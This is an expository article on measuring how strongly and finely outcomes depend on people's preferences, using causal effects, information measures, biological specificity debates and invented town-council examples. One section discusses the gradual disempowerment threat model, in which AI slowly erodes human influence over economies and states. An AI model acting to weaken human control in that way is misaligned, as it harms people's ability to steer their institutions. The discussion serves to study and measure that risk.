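# Measuring how strongly and how finely outcomes depend on people's preferences

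## What it means to measure how far outcomes depend on preferences

People's preferences help to cause the laws they live under, the goods in their shops and the state of their streets. Measuring how large a cause they are means finding out how much a population's laws, markets and living conditions would change if it wanted something different, and how closely the change would follow what people wanted. Statisticians, philosophers of biology and political scientists have built measures that could help, mostly while working on other problems, but these measures can give different results for the same case.

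People can get what they want without the outcome depending on their preferences. A town may have exactly the roads its residents like because officials in a distant ministry happen to like the same ones. If the residents changed their minds and the officials did not, the roads would stay as they were. Political scientists call a match between outcomes and preferences "congruence", whatever produced it.

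### A town and its road budget

Suppose a town council sets a budget for roads every spring. In some years most residents want more road spending, and in others most want less. The majority's preference, which is either "less" or "more", and the council's spending, in millions of dollars a year, are both variables, meaning things that can take different values. A causal graph consists of variables joined by arrows, each standing for a direct causal influence. In this example, an arrow runs from preference to spending. "Direct" means that no other variable in the graph lies between the two. If we add the make-up of the council to the graph of the same town, the single arrow becomes a chain from preference to council to spending.

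The weather belongs in the graph as well. A harsh winter breaks up the road surface. Residents drive over the holes and want more spending, and the council has to fill the worst of them whatever residents want, so arrows run from winter to both preference and spending. Say that half of all winters are harsh, and that the majority wants more spending after 80 per cent of harsh winters and after 20 per cent of mild ones. Average spending, in millions of dollars, is as follows:

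| | Majority wants less | Majority wants more |
|---|---|---|
| Mild winter | 4 | 5 |
| Harsh winter | 7 | 8 |

Someone who checks the town's records would find that in years when residents wanted more, the council spent $7.4 million on average, since four in five of those years followed a harsh winter (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5). In years when they wanted less, it spent $4.6 million. Most of the $2.8 million gap is due to snow, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole gap to the residents' influence.

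Statisticians call this confounding, which occurs when a common cause makes two variables move together, apart from any effect one has on the other. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate it with a job-training programme. People with more schooling or stronger motivation may be more likely both to enrol and to find work anyway, so simply comparing those who enrolled with those who did not will mislead. Sometimes the common cause accounts for the whole association. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes a woman whose occasional potassium deficiency makes her eat bananas and also gives her migraines. Under the entry's probabilities, she has a migraine on about 65 per cent of the days when she eats a banana and about 12 per cent of the days when she does not. If someone else decided whether she ate a banana, the figure would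 be 26 per cent either way.

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside the system, so that the variable's usual causes no longer determine it, while the rest of the system works as before. In a causal graph, it removes the arrows pointing into that variable. An intervention that sets X to x is written do(X = x). Observation only records the value that the usual causes produced.

The average causal effect is the change in the mean of the outcome when the cause is set to one value instead of another. For a cause with two values and a numerical outcome, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, write it as a difference of two means:

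ACE = E(Y | do(X = 1)) − E(Y | do(X = 0))

In the town, X is the majority's preference and Y is spending. Setting the preference to "more" does not change the winters, half of which are still harsh, so mean spending is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = $6.5 million. Setting it to "less" gives a mean of 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 4 = $5.5 million. The average causal effect is the difference, $1 million a year, which is a little over a third of the gap in the records.

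Researchers can't set the residents' preferences directly. They also can't observe both potential budgets for the same spring, one for each preference, because the council passes only one. Wang and colleagues therefore describe causal inference as a missing-data problem, which researchers can work around by averaging over many cases if certain assumptions hold. Here the chief assumption is that winter is the only common cause of the residents' preferences and the budget. An analyst can then compare harsh-winter years with each other and mild-winter years with each other, find a difference of $1 million in both groups, and get the right answer without intervening on anybody. But the method fails if the owner of the local paper influences both the residents and the council and nobody has recorded it.

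Another limitation, which Janzing and colleagues point out, is that a difference of means does not capture any other change in the outcome. For example, a council might spend exactly $6 million on roads when residents want less, but toss a coin to choose between $3 million and $9 million when they want more. The mean is $6 million in both cases, so the average causal effect is zero, even though residents' preferences affect what the council spends.

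### Counting in bits

Information theory can register that difference. It starts from entropy, which is uncertainty about a variable, in bits. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023), in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, give the standard definition:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

To calculate entropy in bits, we multiply each value's probability by the base-two logarithm of that probability, add up the results and reverse the sign. A fair coin has two values, each with probability one half, so its entropy is one bit. The result of a ballot with four equally likely road plans has an entropy of two bits, which is also the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out which plan won. If one plan has a 70 per cent chance of winning and the other three have 10 per cent each, the entropy drops to about 1.36 bits, because the result is less uncertain.

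Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The last term is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. In the earlier example of four equally likely plans, if two are cheap and two are expensive, learning only that a cheap plan won reduces the uncertainty from two bits to one, so it provides one bit of information. For the coin-tossing council, if both preferences are equally likely, spending has an entropy of 1.5 bits, and an average of half a bit remains once the residents' preference is known. The mutual information is therefore one bit, even though the average causal effect was zero.

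Measuring dependence in bits does not remove confounding. Simoes and colleagues model an ice-cream shop where warm weather raises both sales and the number of people wearing shorts, while advertising raises sales independently. Shorts have about 0.56 bits of mutual information with sales, and advertising has about 0.41. An owner who relied on these figures would favor handing out shorts over advertising, even though shorts don't raise sales. As with means, the solution is to set the cause by intervention and compute the information from the resulting outcomes.

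### Strong causes and fine causes

Average effects and bits come apart for a reason that matters a good deal when the cause is what people want. A cause can be strong, in that it moves the outcome a long way, or fine, in that it offers many distinct outcomes to choose from (philosophers of biology call this fineness causal specificity). Take two more invented councils. In both towns the residents' preference has four possible values, all equally likely, and nothing confounds it. One council lurches:

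| Residents want | The lurching council spends ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Much less | 2.0 |
| A little less | 2.0 |
| A little more | 10.0 |
| Much more | 10.0 |

The other is cautious:

| Residents want | The cautious council spends ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Much less | 5.9 |
| A little less | 6.0 |
| A little more | 6.1 |
| Much more | 6.2 |

Moving the residents from "much less" to "much more" shifts the lurching council's budget by $8 million and the cautious council's by $0.3 million. By that measure, residents have about 27 times as much influence over the lurching council. But that council has only two possible budgets, which is one bit, so a majority that wants to spend slightly more on roads gets the same large increase as one that wants to spend much more. The cautious council has a different budget for each of the four wishes, which is two bits.

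The number of bits does not depend on how many dollars separate the spending levels, but random variation can easily obscure small differences. Suppose that each year's work overruns by either nothing or $0.1 million, with equal chances. The lurching council keeps its one bit, because nobody could confuse $2.1 million with $10 million. The cautious council's two bits fall to 1.25, since a final bill of $6.1 million could now come from either of two wishes. The average effects do not change. Anyone who looked only at strength would therefore rate the lurching council more democratic, while anyone who looked only at bits might prefer the cautious council, even though no driver would notice its responses.

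### Why people are asking now

Much of the recent interest comes from an argument about AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI could gradually reduce human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden takeover. People control these systems explicitly, through means such as votes and purchases. They also have implicit control because economies and states have not been able to function without human participation, which has tended to keep them roughly in line with what humans want. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, people are needed less, and their explicit controls can weaken too. Losses of influence in one domain then lead to losses in another, because economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change alters how people buy and vote. They argue that this process could end in an effectively irreversible loss of influence,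 which they count as an existential catastrophe even if no single step looks like one.

A careless measurement would miss the implicit control. Suppose that the town's road crews live in the town, and that the council keeps the streets decent partly because the crews would otherwise move away. If machines replaced the crews, residents' preferences would no longer affect the roads in this way, even though the ballot paper, turnout and election rules stayed the same. A study of votes alone would not detect this change, whereas an intervention on what residents want would capture their influence through both votes and the crews' ability to leave.

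*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the longer version of the same argument, calls for ways to detect and quantify the loss, but concedes that many of these systems lack any outside reference point for judging how well they serve people. Its suggested indicators include AI's share of GDP, the share of widely consumed content that humans mainly created, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether humans can still understand it. These indicators are useful, but they don't measure influence. A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, points out a problem with counting AI use. If everyone has AI write all their code, they may be losing control of their software or getting much more of what they want from it, and the count would be the same. Distinguishing these cases requires a causal measure. It also requires repeated measurement, if Moon and Boudreaux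 (2026) are right in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* that gradual disempowerment is dangerous because no single change appears catastrophic.

### Three choices nobody can avoid

The first step is to choose a preference variable. This is usually an aggregate preference, one number computed from many people's wishes, and the choice of number can determine the result. Suppose five residents want road budgets of $2, $4, $6, $8 and $10 million, and the council spends $6 million, which is both the mean and the median. If the resident who wanted $10 million now wants $20 million, the mean rises to $8 million, but the median and the budget stay at $6 million. Using the mean would show the council ignoring a large shift in opinion, while using the median would show no shift to follow. The result depends just as much on whose wishes are counted. *How Could AI Eliminate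 Humanity?* (2026) uses a score from 0 to 1 for effective human influence, and acknowledges that the score does not specify how that influence is distributed among people.

Preferences are also awkward to intervene on, because their average causal effect is well defined only if we specify how they changed. Wang and colleagues warn against treatments that come in several versions under one name, and give the classic example of obesity as a cause of heart disease. "Residents want better roads" seems to have the same problem. A newspaper campaign, an influx of commuters or a fatal accident could each produce the same majority, and a council might well respond differently to each.

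The outcome variable should be chosen with the same care. It could be the budget the council approves, the money it spends or the smoothness of the road. If the price of asphalt doubles, residents might have complete control over the budget but very little over the smoothness of the road. It also matters how finely the outcome is recorded. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the recorded outcome, so a study that records only whether a measure passed or failed will find at most one bit of influence, however closely the details of the measure followed what people wanted.

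The remaining choice is the distribution of preference changes, meaning which changes to consider and how much weight to give each. For the average causal effect, this means choosing which two values to compare. In the lurching town, going from "much less" to "a little less" has no effect, and going from "a little less" to "a little more" has an effect of $8 million. Measures in bits depend more heavily on the distribution. *Measuring Causal Specificity* (2022) shows that the specificity of a cause is not well defined without a probability distribution over its states. For the cautious council without the overruns, the mutual information falls from two bits to about 0.24 if residents want "a little more" in 97 per cent of years and each of the other three levels in 1 per cent. The council would still respond to every wish exactly as before.

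Janzing and colleagues distinguish between factual influence, computed with the distribution that actually occurs, and potential influence, for which they point to channel capacity, the most information the cause could convey under any distribution. The cautious council's capacity is two bits whatever its residents usually want. Janzing and colleagues prefer the factual version, partly because the effects of rare values are hard to estimate from sparse data, and that is sensible for many purposes. But it is poorly suited to asking what would happen if a population wanted something different. People who have wanted much the same thing for decades will score close to zero under any government, including one that would obey them at once if they changed their minds. Capacity can overstate influence, because it includes settings that people would never choose or would not know how to reach. The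 forum post on disempowerment makes a similar point about formal measures of power, which is that someone holding a remote control for the universe is not particularly empowered if they have no idea what the buttons do.

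## Genes and splicing: measuring causal specificity

Philosophers of biology have argued over which changes in a cause to count, because a dispute about genes depends on the answer. A cell needs thousands of things to make a protein, and DNA is only one of them. Yet biologists often describe DNA as carrying the information for the protein and treat the rest as machinery. Supporters of Developmental Systems Theory, which stresses how many factors shape a growing organism, object that nobody has justified this special treatment. One reply is that DNA is the more specific cause. Philosophers developed a measure of specificity to check that reply, and it also works when the cause is people's preferences.

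### How a cell makes a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds, and DNA is a chain of bases, which come in four. An enzyme called RNA polymerase copies a stretch of DNA into a similar molecule called RNA. The cell then reads the RNA three bases at a time, and each triplet stands for one amino acid, so changing a base in the DNA can change an amino acid in the protein. In *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity about Genetic Causes*, Weber (2017) contrasts this with interfering with the polymerase, which affects whether and how quickly the cell makes the protein, but not the order of its amino acids.

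Splicing makes the comparison harder. In animals and plants, the cell cuts some stretches out of the RNA and joins the rest before using it to make a protein. Different cells can keep different stretches, so a single gene can produce several proteins. In an extreme case, fruit flies can splice the RNA from DSCAM, a gene for a protein on the surface of nerve cells, in 38,016 ways. The splicing machinery therefore seems able to determine which of many proteins a cell makes, too.

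### From influence to bits

In 2010, the philosopher of science James Woodward described a specific cause as one whose many possible states match up almost one to one with the many possible states of its effect. Setting the cause to a given state should nearly always produce the same effect, few states of the cause should share an effect, and most states of the effect should result from some state of the cause.

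Woodward adapted this from the philosopher David Lewis. For Lewis, one event influences another if altering the first in a range of small ways would have altered the second. If someone throws a stone at a bottle slightly harder, or a moment later, the bottle shatters slightly differently. Weber describes two changes Woodward made. Lewis used influence to define causation, while Woodward defined causation through interventions and used influence only to distinguish kinds of causes. Woodward also dropped the requirement that the alterations be small.

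Woodward also described a separate ideal, in which a cause has only one effect, and that effect has no other cause. Bourrat (2019), in *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction*, repeats Woodward's example of smoking and lung cancer. Smoking has many other effects, and lung cancer has other causes, such as asbestos, so the relationship is far from the ideal even though the causal link is beyond doubt.

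Stability is a separate property: a causal relationship is stable if it continues to hold when background conditions change. The blog post *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* gives the example of a hypothetical woman who is illiterate because her deeply racist society denies schooling to people with dark skin. Skin colour affects literacy there, but it wouldn't in a society that taught everyone to read. A town's influence over its roads could be unstable in the same way if it lasted only as long as a sympathetic minister held office.

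Phrases such as "many states" and "almost one to one" don't let anyone compare DNA with splicing. Paul Griffiths and colleagues supplied a number in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, which first appeared in 2015:

specificity = H(E) − H(E | do(C))

Here C is the cause and E is the effect. The formula gives the mutual information between C and E when we set C by intervention, choosing the probability of each of its states. This quantity is the simplest case of information flow, a measure for larger networks.

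If the cause's state fully determines the effect, the specificity is H(E). If there are also N equally likely effects, it equals log₂ N. For the fruit fly's splicing machinery, that is log₂ 38,016, or 15.2 bits. Griffiths and colleagues were comparing neurons within one fly's brain, and they assumed that all of these carry the same DSCAM gene. The DNA's specificity is therefore zero, because a cause that never varies can't account for any differences.

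Weber (2016), in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, sets this result beside two others from the same work:

| Case | Genes | Splice variants per gene | DNA (bits) | Splicing (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSCAM in fruit-fly neurons | 1 | 38,016 | 0 | 15.2 |
| The two human versions of DSCAM | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Vertebrate cell adhesion molecules | about 100 | about 150 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

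Splicing scores higher than DNA in all three, but its lead shrinks from 15.2 bits to 0.6. Griffiths and colleagues concluded that DNA and splicing are both important in the vertebrate case. These figures don't support the view that specificity is what makes DNA special.

### Actual, possible and relevant variation

Like the cautious council's score, these figures depend on which states of the cause we include and how likely we make each one. Griffiths and colleagues wanted to measure actual variation, meaning the states that occur in a real population, at the frequencies found there. But they had no data on those frequencies, so they treated all splice variants as equally common, which Weber objects is very unlikely. If, for example, one DSCAM variant made up 90 per cent of the total and the other 38,015 shared the rest equally, the score for splicing would fall from 15.2 bits to about 2.

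The same mechanism's score changes whenever the population changes, a deeper problem that better data would not solve. Some precursors of red blood cells make only one protein under certain conditions. If specificity is measured by actual variation, the genes in these cells have none, although, as Weber points out, they do the same job there as in any other cell.

The obvious alternative is to count every possible state of the cause. Weber does this for a gene of 999 bases, which is about average. It codes for 333 amino acids, so there are 20³³³ possible proteins. If all are equally likely, DNA's specificity is 333 × log₂ 20, or about 1,439 bits, far more than splicing can reach. (Weber gives 1,441.6, a small error.)

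But "every possible state" is too broad. The cell reads RNA using small molecules called tRNAs, which match each triplet of bases to its amino acid. Weber imagines someone changing those matches after every step, so that the same triplet stands for a different amino acid each time it comes up. With the right sequence of changes, this person could make any protein from any RNA, even from a strand that repeated a single base. The tRNAs would then be as specific a cause as the genes. This is physically possible, but no cell does it, and biologists have no reason to care about it.

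Weber therefore proposes counting the states that biologically normal interventions could produce, which he calls relevant variation. Natural processes must be able to bring about such an intervention with non-negligible probability, and it must leave the rest of the organism working normally. A mutation in one base qualifies, but rewriting the genetic code at every step does not.

He then argues that splicing has no relevant variation beyond what we already see. The cutting enzymes recognise short marker sequences in the RNA. If we altered the enzymes so that they looked for different markers, they would be unlikely to find a usable set in the same RNA, and splicing would stop altogether. So fruit-fly splicing stays at 15.2 bits. DNA, by contrast, can mutate. Weber considers a protein of 333 amino acids with substitutions at two places, which he thinks could easily happen within a few generations.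 There are 333 × 332 / 2 pairs of places and 20² ways to fill each pair:

log₂ (333 × 332 / 2 × 20²) ≈ 24.4 bits

DNA is now ahead by 9 bits, without counting astronomical numbers of imaginary proteins. But the result depends on allowing two mutations. With one, the same formula gives log₂ (333 × 20), or 12.7 bits, and splicing is ahead. DSCAM is longer than the average gene, however. Weber puts it at about 6,000 bases, enough for 2,000 amino acids, which raises the figure for one mutation to 15.3 bits, almost a tie. But changing a single base can turn a triplet into only nine others, so at most nine new amino acids are possible at each position, and the figure falls to 14.1 bits. With two mutations DNA is ahead under any of these assumptions, but the idea of a biologically normal intervention gives no reason to allow two rather than one.

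The calculation also treats every double mutant as equally likely, which is the assumption Weber criticised when discussing splicing. If one copy of the gene in a thousand had a double mutation and the rest were unchanged, the score would be about 0.04 bits. Weber can answer that he is measuring what DNA could do within a realistic range, not what it usually does, and that seems a reasonable thing to measure. But then "relevant" only determines which states to include, and someone still has to decide how to weight them.

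His conclusion still holds for most genes. A gene with three splice variants has 1.6 bits of specificity from splicing, and the gene's sequence easily exceeds that even if we allow only one mutation. For DSCAM, though, the ranking depends on how far we let the sequence vary from its present state.

In his later paper, Weber tries to make that distance precise. Drawing on work by Huber, he treats biological possibility as a matter of degree that depends on where a lineage starts. The less editing it takes to turn one genome into another, measured for example by the number of mutations, the more possible the second is relative to the first. This brings back something like Lewis's requirement that alterations be small. It doesn't set a cut-off, but it makes clear what a cut-off would limit.

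### Simple triggers and complicated effects

In 1924 Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold transplanted a small cluster of cells into a developing salamander, which then grew a second head. Later experiments showed that the surrounding cells could already build a head and that the cluster only triggered them, though biologists had at first supposed that it directed the building in detail. Biologists call such a cause permissive, and they call a cause instructive if it determines which of many things will happen.

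Woodward suggested that permissive causes might simply be less specific than instructive ones. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, argues that comparing their specificities isn't enough to distinguish them. He starts from Woodward's example of a radio with an on-off switch and a tuning dial. If the dial has eight equally likely stations and the radio is on half the time, the switch has 1 bit of specificity for what we hear and the dial has 1.5, which hardly seems to reflect how different they are. With four stations, both would have 1 bit.

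The dial scores so low because it does nothing half the time. Calcott prefers to treat the switch as a background condition and measure the dial separately in each state. The dial then has 3 bits when the radio is on and none when it is off. The switch has 1 bit, which measures its effect on whether the dial works.

The same measure applies directly to politics. Suppose a town can choose among eight road plans, but only in years when a ministry provides a grant, which is half of them. In the other years nothing gets built. The figures are the same as for the radio, so residents have 1.5 bits of influence over their roads. This is an average: they have full control in some years and none in others, and the ministry decides which years those are.

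Bourrat thinks Calcott overlooked Woodward's ideal of one cause for one effect, and so gave up too early on comparing the two causes directly. Bourrat applies this ideal to the states of variables, so each state of the cause must have its own effect and each effect must come from only one state of the cause. To measure departures from the ideal, he adds the uncertainty about the effect when the cause is known to the uncertainty about the cause when the effect is known. He then divides the sum by the joint entropy of the two, which is the total uncertainty about both. The result is 0 for a perfect one-to-one match and 1 for no relationship.

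On this measure, an instructive cause has more bits than its rivals and is closer to one-to-one. The radio's dial meets both conditions only if it has about ten stations or more. With eight stations, the dial scores 0.625 and the switch scores 0.6. Lower scores are closer to one-to-one, so the switch is slightly closer, and Bourrat accepts that the distinction loses its appeal in that case.

Calcott, in *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes*, replies that subtracting Bourrat's score from one gives a simpler formula:

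one-to-one score = I(C; E) / H(C, E)

Here the cause is again set by intervention. The numerator is the specificity measure of Griffiths and colleagues and the denominator is the joint entropy, so the score is the same measure rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Calcott sees no reason to merge it with the number of bits, since a cause can score high on one and lower on the other. DNA, for example, has a vast range, but its one-to-one score is only about 0.7 because its 64 triplets stand for only 20 amino acids, so many different sequences produce the same protein.

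Calcott also objects that Bourrat simply assumes a link between being permissive and being a background condition. Spemann and Mangold's cluster was a trigger, not a background condition, yet it turned out to be permissive. Such cases interest Calcott because a simple switch reliably produces something complicated, so the complexity must come from elsewhere, typically the DNA. *Being Precise about Precision and One-to-one Specificity* (Bourrat 2019) denies that Calcott clarified Bourrat's measure, and that the richer model Calcott built to replace the radio is better than an extended radio.

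Calcott has the stronger argument about history, but both sides offer something useful for measuring preferences. When a town votes yes or no on a 300-page development plan, its residents, like those of the lurching town, may have a large average effect but have at most one bit of control. Veto power has the same limit. Whoever wrote the plan decides its contents. A yes-or-no vote can easily have a perfect one-to-one score, but neither that score nor a large effect would show that residents had shaped the plan.

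### Which opinions to count

The three kinds of variation give very different results for the same government. Suppose residents may want any road budget from $1 million to $16 million, in whole millions. State law requires the council to spend at least $4 million, and a local tax cap prevents it from spending more than $9 million. Between those limits, it spends exactly what residents want. Nothing else affects the budget. We set residents' wishes by intervention, giving equal weight to each of the 16 possible wishes.

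Of the sixteen wishes, the eight from $9 million up lead to a budget of $9 million, and the four from $1 million to $4 million lead to a budget of $4 million. The other four each lead to a budget of their own. The entropy of the budget is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 4 × (1/16 × 4), which is 2 bits.

Now suppose that in the past twenty years residents have only wanted $7 million or $8 million, equally often. But new housing is going up, and over the next decade they might want anything from $8 million to $15 million.

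| Wishes counted | Entropy of wishes (bits) | Specificity (bits) | One-to-one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conceivable: $1–16 million | 4 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Actually held: $7–8 million | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plausible in future: $8–15 million | 3 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

The council's record makes it look perfectly responsive because residents have never wanted a budget that the tax cap would rule out. Once the town grows, seven of the eight budgets residents might plausibly want lead to the same $9 million budget. Even an accurate study of the past twenty years could fail to reveal this.

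Counting every conceivable wish does reveal the limits, but the score then depends on where we end the list. If we extend it to $1,000 million, the specificity falls from 2 bits to 0.08, although the council behaves the same way. A longer list lowers the score here because all the extra wishes lead to the same budget, whereas with DNA it inflated the score because each new protein was a new effect.

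Plausible wishes are the best ones to use when we want to know what would happen if the population wanted something different. But the score then includes a forecast of what people might come to want. If a factory closure seemed more likely than new housing, and residents might come to want anything from $5 million to $8 million, the council would have 2 bits of specificity and a perfect one-to-one score. Weber's idea of distance from the present state suggests starting with how far opinion has moved before, here and in similar towns, and what moved it. Analysts will still disagree about which wishes are plausible, so they should publish their list of wishes with the score.

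Governments also pose a problem that genes don't, because a government can influence which opinions its people are likely to form. If officials controlled the local news well enough that nobody ever came to want more than $8 million, wishes above the cap would no longer be plausible, and the town's one-to-one score would rise from 0.18 to 1 without any change in how the council responded to anyone.

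## Three- and four-variable networks: where the measures disagree

Causal specificity compares one cause with one effect, but a population is rarely a single cause, because it contains groups whose wishes affect the same decision. When an outcome has two causes, measures that agree in simpler cases can disagree, with one giving 0 bits and another giving 1 bit for the same arrow. These disagreements can occur in networks of only three or four yes-or-no variables, which are small enough to work out by hand.

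### Two towns and one swimming pool

A county can afford one swimming pool. If exactly one of its two towns, Easton and Weston, wants the pool, the county builds it there. If neither wants it, the county builds nothing. If both want it, their councillors block each other and the county builds nothing. Each town wants the pool in half of all budget rounds, independently of the other. A rule that gives "yes" only when exactly one of two inputs is "yes" is called an exclusive-or.

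If we set Easton's wish to "yes", the county builds whenever Weston says "no", which is half the time. If we set it to "no", the county builds whenever Weston says "yes", which is also half the time. Easton's average causal effect on whether the county builds is therefore zero. Its wish also explains none of the variance in the outcome and has no mutual information with it. But for anyone who knows what Weston wants, Easton's wish settles the matter. Conditional mutual information captures this:

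I(X; Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X, Z)

In this network, the conditional mutual information between X and Y given Z is 1 bit, which means that X provides an average of 1 bit about Y to someone who already knows Z. Janzing and colleagues use this network to rule out the average causal effect and explained variance as general measures of causal strength.

The exact zero depends on the even split. If Weston wanted the pool in only 10 per cent of rounds, Easton could raise the chance of a pool from 10 to 90 per cent by changing its mind. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (Jansma, 2025) divides the largest change in the mean outcome that a set of causes can produce into three parts: what either cause could produce alone (redundant), what only one of them could produce alone (unique) and what requires both to move together (synergistic). With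 the even split, the whole change is synergistic. If both towns want the pool in 10 per cent of rounds, 0.8 is redundant and 0.2 synergistic.

The same method works when each town has a veto, so that a plan passes only if both approve. If each town approves 90 per cent of plans, either one can change the chance of passing by 0.9 on its own. If each approves only 10 per cent, either one can change it by only 0.1, and changing it by the remaining 0.9 takes both towns. A town's power under the same rule therefore depends on how often the other town approves.

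*Observational causality by states and interaction type for scientific discovery* (2025) sorts influence into the same three kinds using only observed states. Jansma objects to an earlier method of this sort, arguing that no causal measure can be derived from the joint distribution alone. The objection is strong when the causes are correlated.

### Groups that want the same thing

A council decides each year whether to spend more or less on parks. It does what homeowners want and ignores tenants. Both groups pick up their views from the same radio station, so they usually agree, and each wants "more" in half of all years. The council's records give these figures:

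| Years in which the groups agree | Tenants and spending (bits) | Homeowners and spending, given tenants (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

The first column of bits is mutual information and the second is conditional mutual information. When the groups always agree, tenants appear to have all the influence and homeowners none, although the council has always ignored tenants. Comparing years with the same winter solved the confounding problem for the road budget, but comparing years in which tenants wanted the same thing fails here because homeowners' wishes don't vary across those years either.

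*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2020) gives an example with this structure. We can always calculate how likely each level of spending is given what tenants want, and the result looks like a channel from tenants to the council. Ay calls this a "ghost channel" because no such channel exists.

The problem also arises over time. Suppose that each year a government enacts what the public wanted the year before, while the public comes to want whatever the government did the year before. If they start out opposed, the law alternates between strict and lax, and so does public opinion, always one step out of line. Transfer entropy is a common measure for such series. It is the information that one series' past provides about the next value of another, beyond what the second series' own past provides:

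TE(X → Y) = I(past of X; Yₜ | past of Y)

Past laws already predict the next law perfectly, so the transfer entropy from public to government is zero. In *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, Ay and Polani (2006) compare this system with one that produces the same records without any contact between public and government. In the second system, the government reverses its own law and the public changes its mind every year. If we changed what the public wanted, next year's law would change in the first system but not in the second.

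Janzing and colleagues show that the problem remains when the copying has small errors. If each side miscopies 10 per cent of the time, the transfer entropy is 0.21 bits, while the mutual information between last year's wish and this year's law is 0.53 bits. If the error rate falls to 1 per cent, the transfer entropy drops to 0.06 bits and the mutual information rises to 0.92. So the public's influence, as measured by transfer entropy, falls as the government follows the public more faithfully. The errors do let an analyst tell the two countries apart, by seeing which side repeats the other's errors.

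Directed information, which adds up similar terms over a whole series, has the same fault. It can be zero even when one series is, in a sense, the other's only cause (Schamberg and Coleman, 2018, *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy*). The monograph *Directed Information* (2026) describes a procedure that first finds and adjusts for confounders, then measures strength with conditional mutual information. The first step is an improvement, but the second would still give homeowners no influence over the parks if it conditioned on tenants' wishes.

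### Information flow

Ay and Polani compare their approach to putting dye in a river to see where the water goes. They set the cause by intervention and measure how much information about it reaches the effect. They can also hold other variables fixed, by intervention as well. The information flow from A to B with S held fixed is

I(A → B | do(S)) = Σ p(s) p(a | do(s)) p(b | do(a, s)) log₂ [p(b | do(a, s)) / p̄(b | do(s))]

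where the sum runs over all values of the three variables. The top of the fraction is the probability of outcome b when we set A to a. The bottom, p̄, is the average of that probability over A's values, weighted by how often each would occur with S fixed. If S is empty, the formula gives the mutual information between A and B when we set A by intervention, using its usual distribution.

The first example is a diamond-shaped network of four variables. In political terms, voters want either high or low taxes, with equal probability, and both chambers of the legislature copy them. If the chambers disagree, the state has no budget and the government shuts down. The mutual information between the chambers is 1 bit, but the flow between them is 0 because neither influences the other.

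The total flow from voters to shutdowns is also 0, because the chambers agree whatever voters want, and the government stays open. If we hold the upper chamber at "low", the flow rises to 1 bit, because voters who want low taxes still get a budget, but voters who want high taxes move the lower chamber and cause a shutdown. Damming one branch of a river could not increase the total flow, and Ay and Polani stress that information doesn't add up as water does.

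Holding a variable fixed can also reduce the flow. Suppose voters decide one yes-or-no question by referendum and leave another to a council that copies their wishes. If each question is a fair coin toss, the total flow from voters to the two decisions is 2 bits. If we fix the council, only the referendum's 1 bit remains. (Path-specific effects also separate the routes by which a cause acts.)

Ay and Polani's mediated case uses the same network, with a tax law as the outcome. Under one constitution, the law follows the lower chamber. Under another, it follows both chambers when they agree, and a coin toss decides it when they don't. Both chambers always copy the voters, so they never disagree and the two constitutions produce identical records. The conditional mutual information between the lower chamber and the law, given the upper chamber, is 0 under both.

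Information flow distinguishes them. Under the first constitution, the flow from the lower chamber to the law, with the upper chamber fixed, is 1 bit. For the second, we fix the upper chamber at "low" and make the lower chamber equally likely to say "low" or "high". If it says "low", the law is low, and if it says "high", the law is equally likely to be low or high. The law is therefore low three times in four, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. Knowing the lower chamber's position leaves an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty, so the flow is 0.31 bits. The lower chamber has less than a third of the influence it had under the first constitution, and a historian could not discover this from the laws passed.

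### Cutting an arrow

Janzing and colleagues began by proposing five postulates that a measure of causal strength should satisfy. Here C(S) is the strength of a set of arrows S, and the parents of Y are its direct causes.

- **P0, causal Markov condition.** If C(S) = 0, the joint distribution must still satisfy the causal Markov condition for the graph without S. This condition requires each variable to be independent of everything it does not affect, once we know its parents. In other words, an arrow has zero strength only if the graph can do without it.
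- **P1, mutual information.** If the whole graph is X → Y, then C(X → Y) = I(X; Y).
- **P2, locality.** C(X → Y) depends only on P(Y | parents of Y) and P(parents of Y). It doesn't matter what causes the parents, or what else X and Y affect.
- **P3, quantitative Markov condition.** C(X → Y) ≥ I(X; Y | other parents of Y). An arrow must be at least as strong as the dependence that only it can explain.
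- **P4, heredity.** If S is part of T and C(T) = 0, then C(S) = 0. If a set of arrows has no strength together, no part of it has any.

Their own measure treats each arrow as a wire. They cut the wire and feed its open end with random values, which occur as often as the cause's real values but are independent of everything else. If Y has two causes, X and Z, cutting X → Y gives a new joint distribution:

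P_cut(x, y, z) = P(x, z) Σ P(y | x′, z) P(x′)

The sum runs over x′, the random values. Causal strength is the relative entropy between the old distribution and the new one:

C(X → Y) = Σ P(x, y, z) log₂ [P(x, y, z) / P_cut(x, y, z)]

Relative entropy is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it grows as the new one makes the real records less likely.

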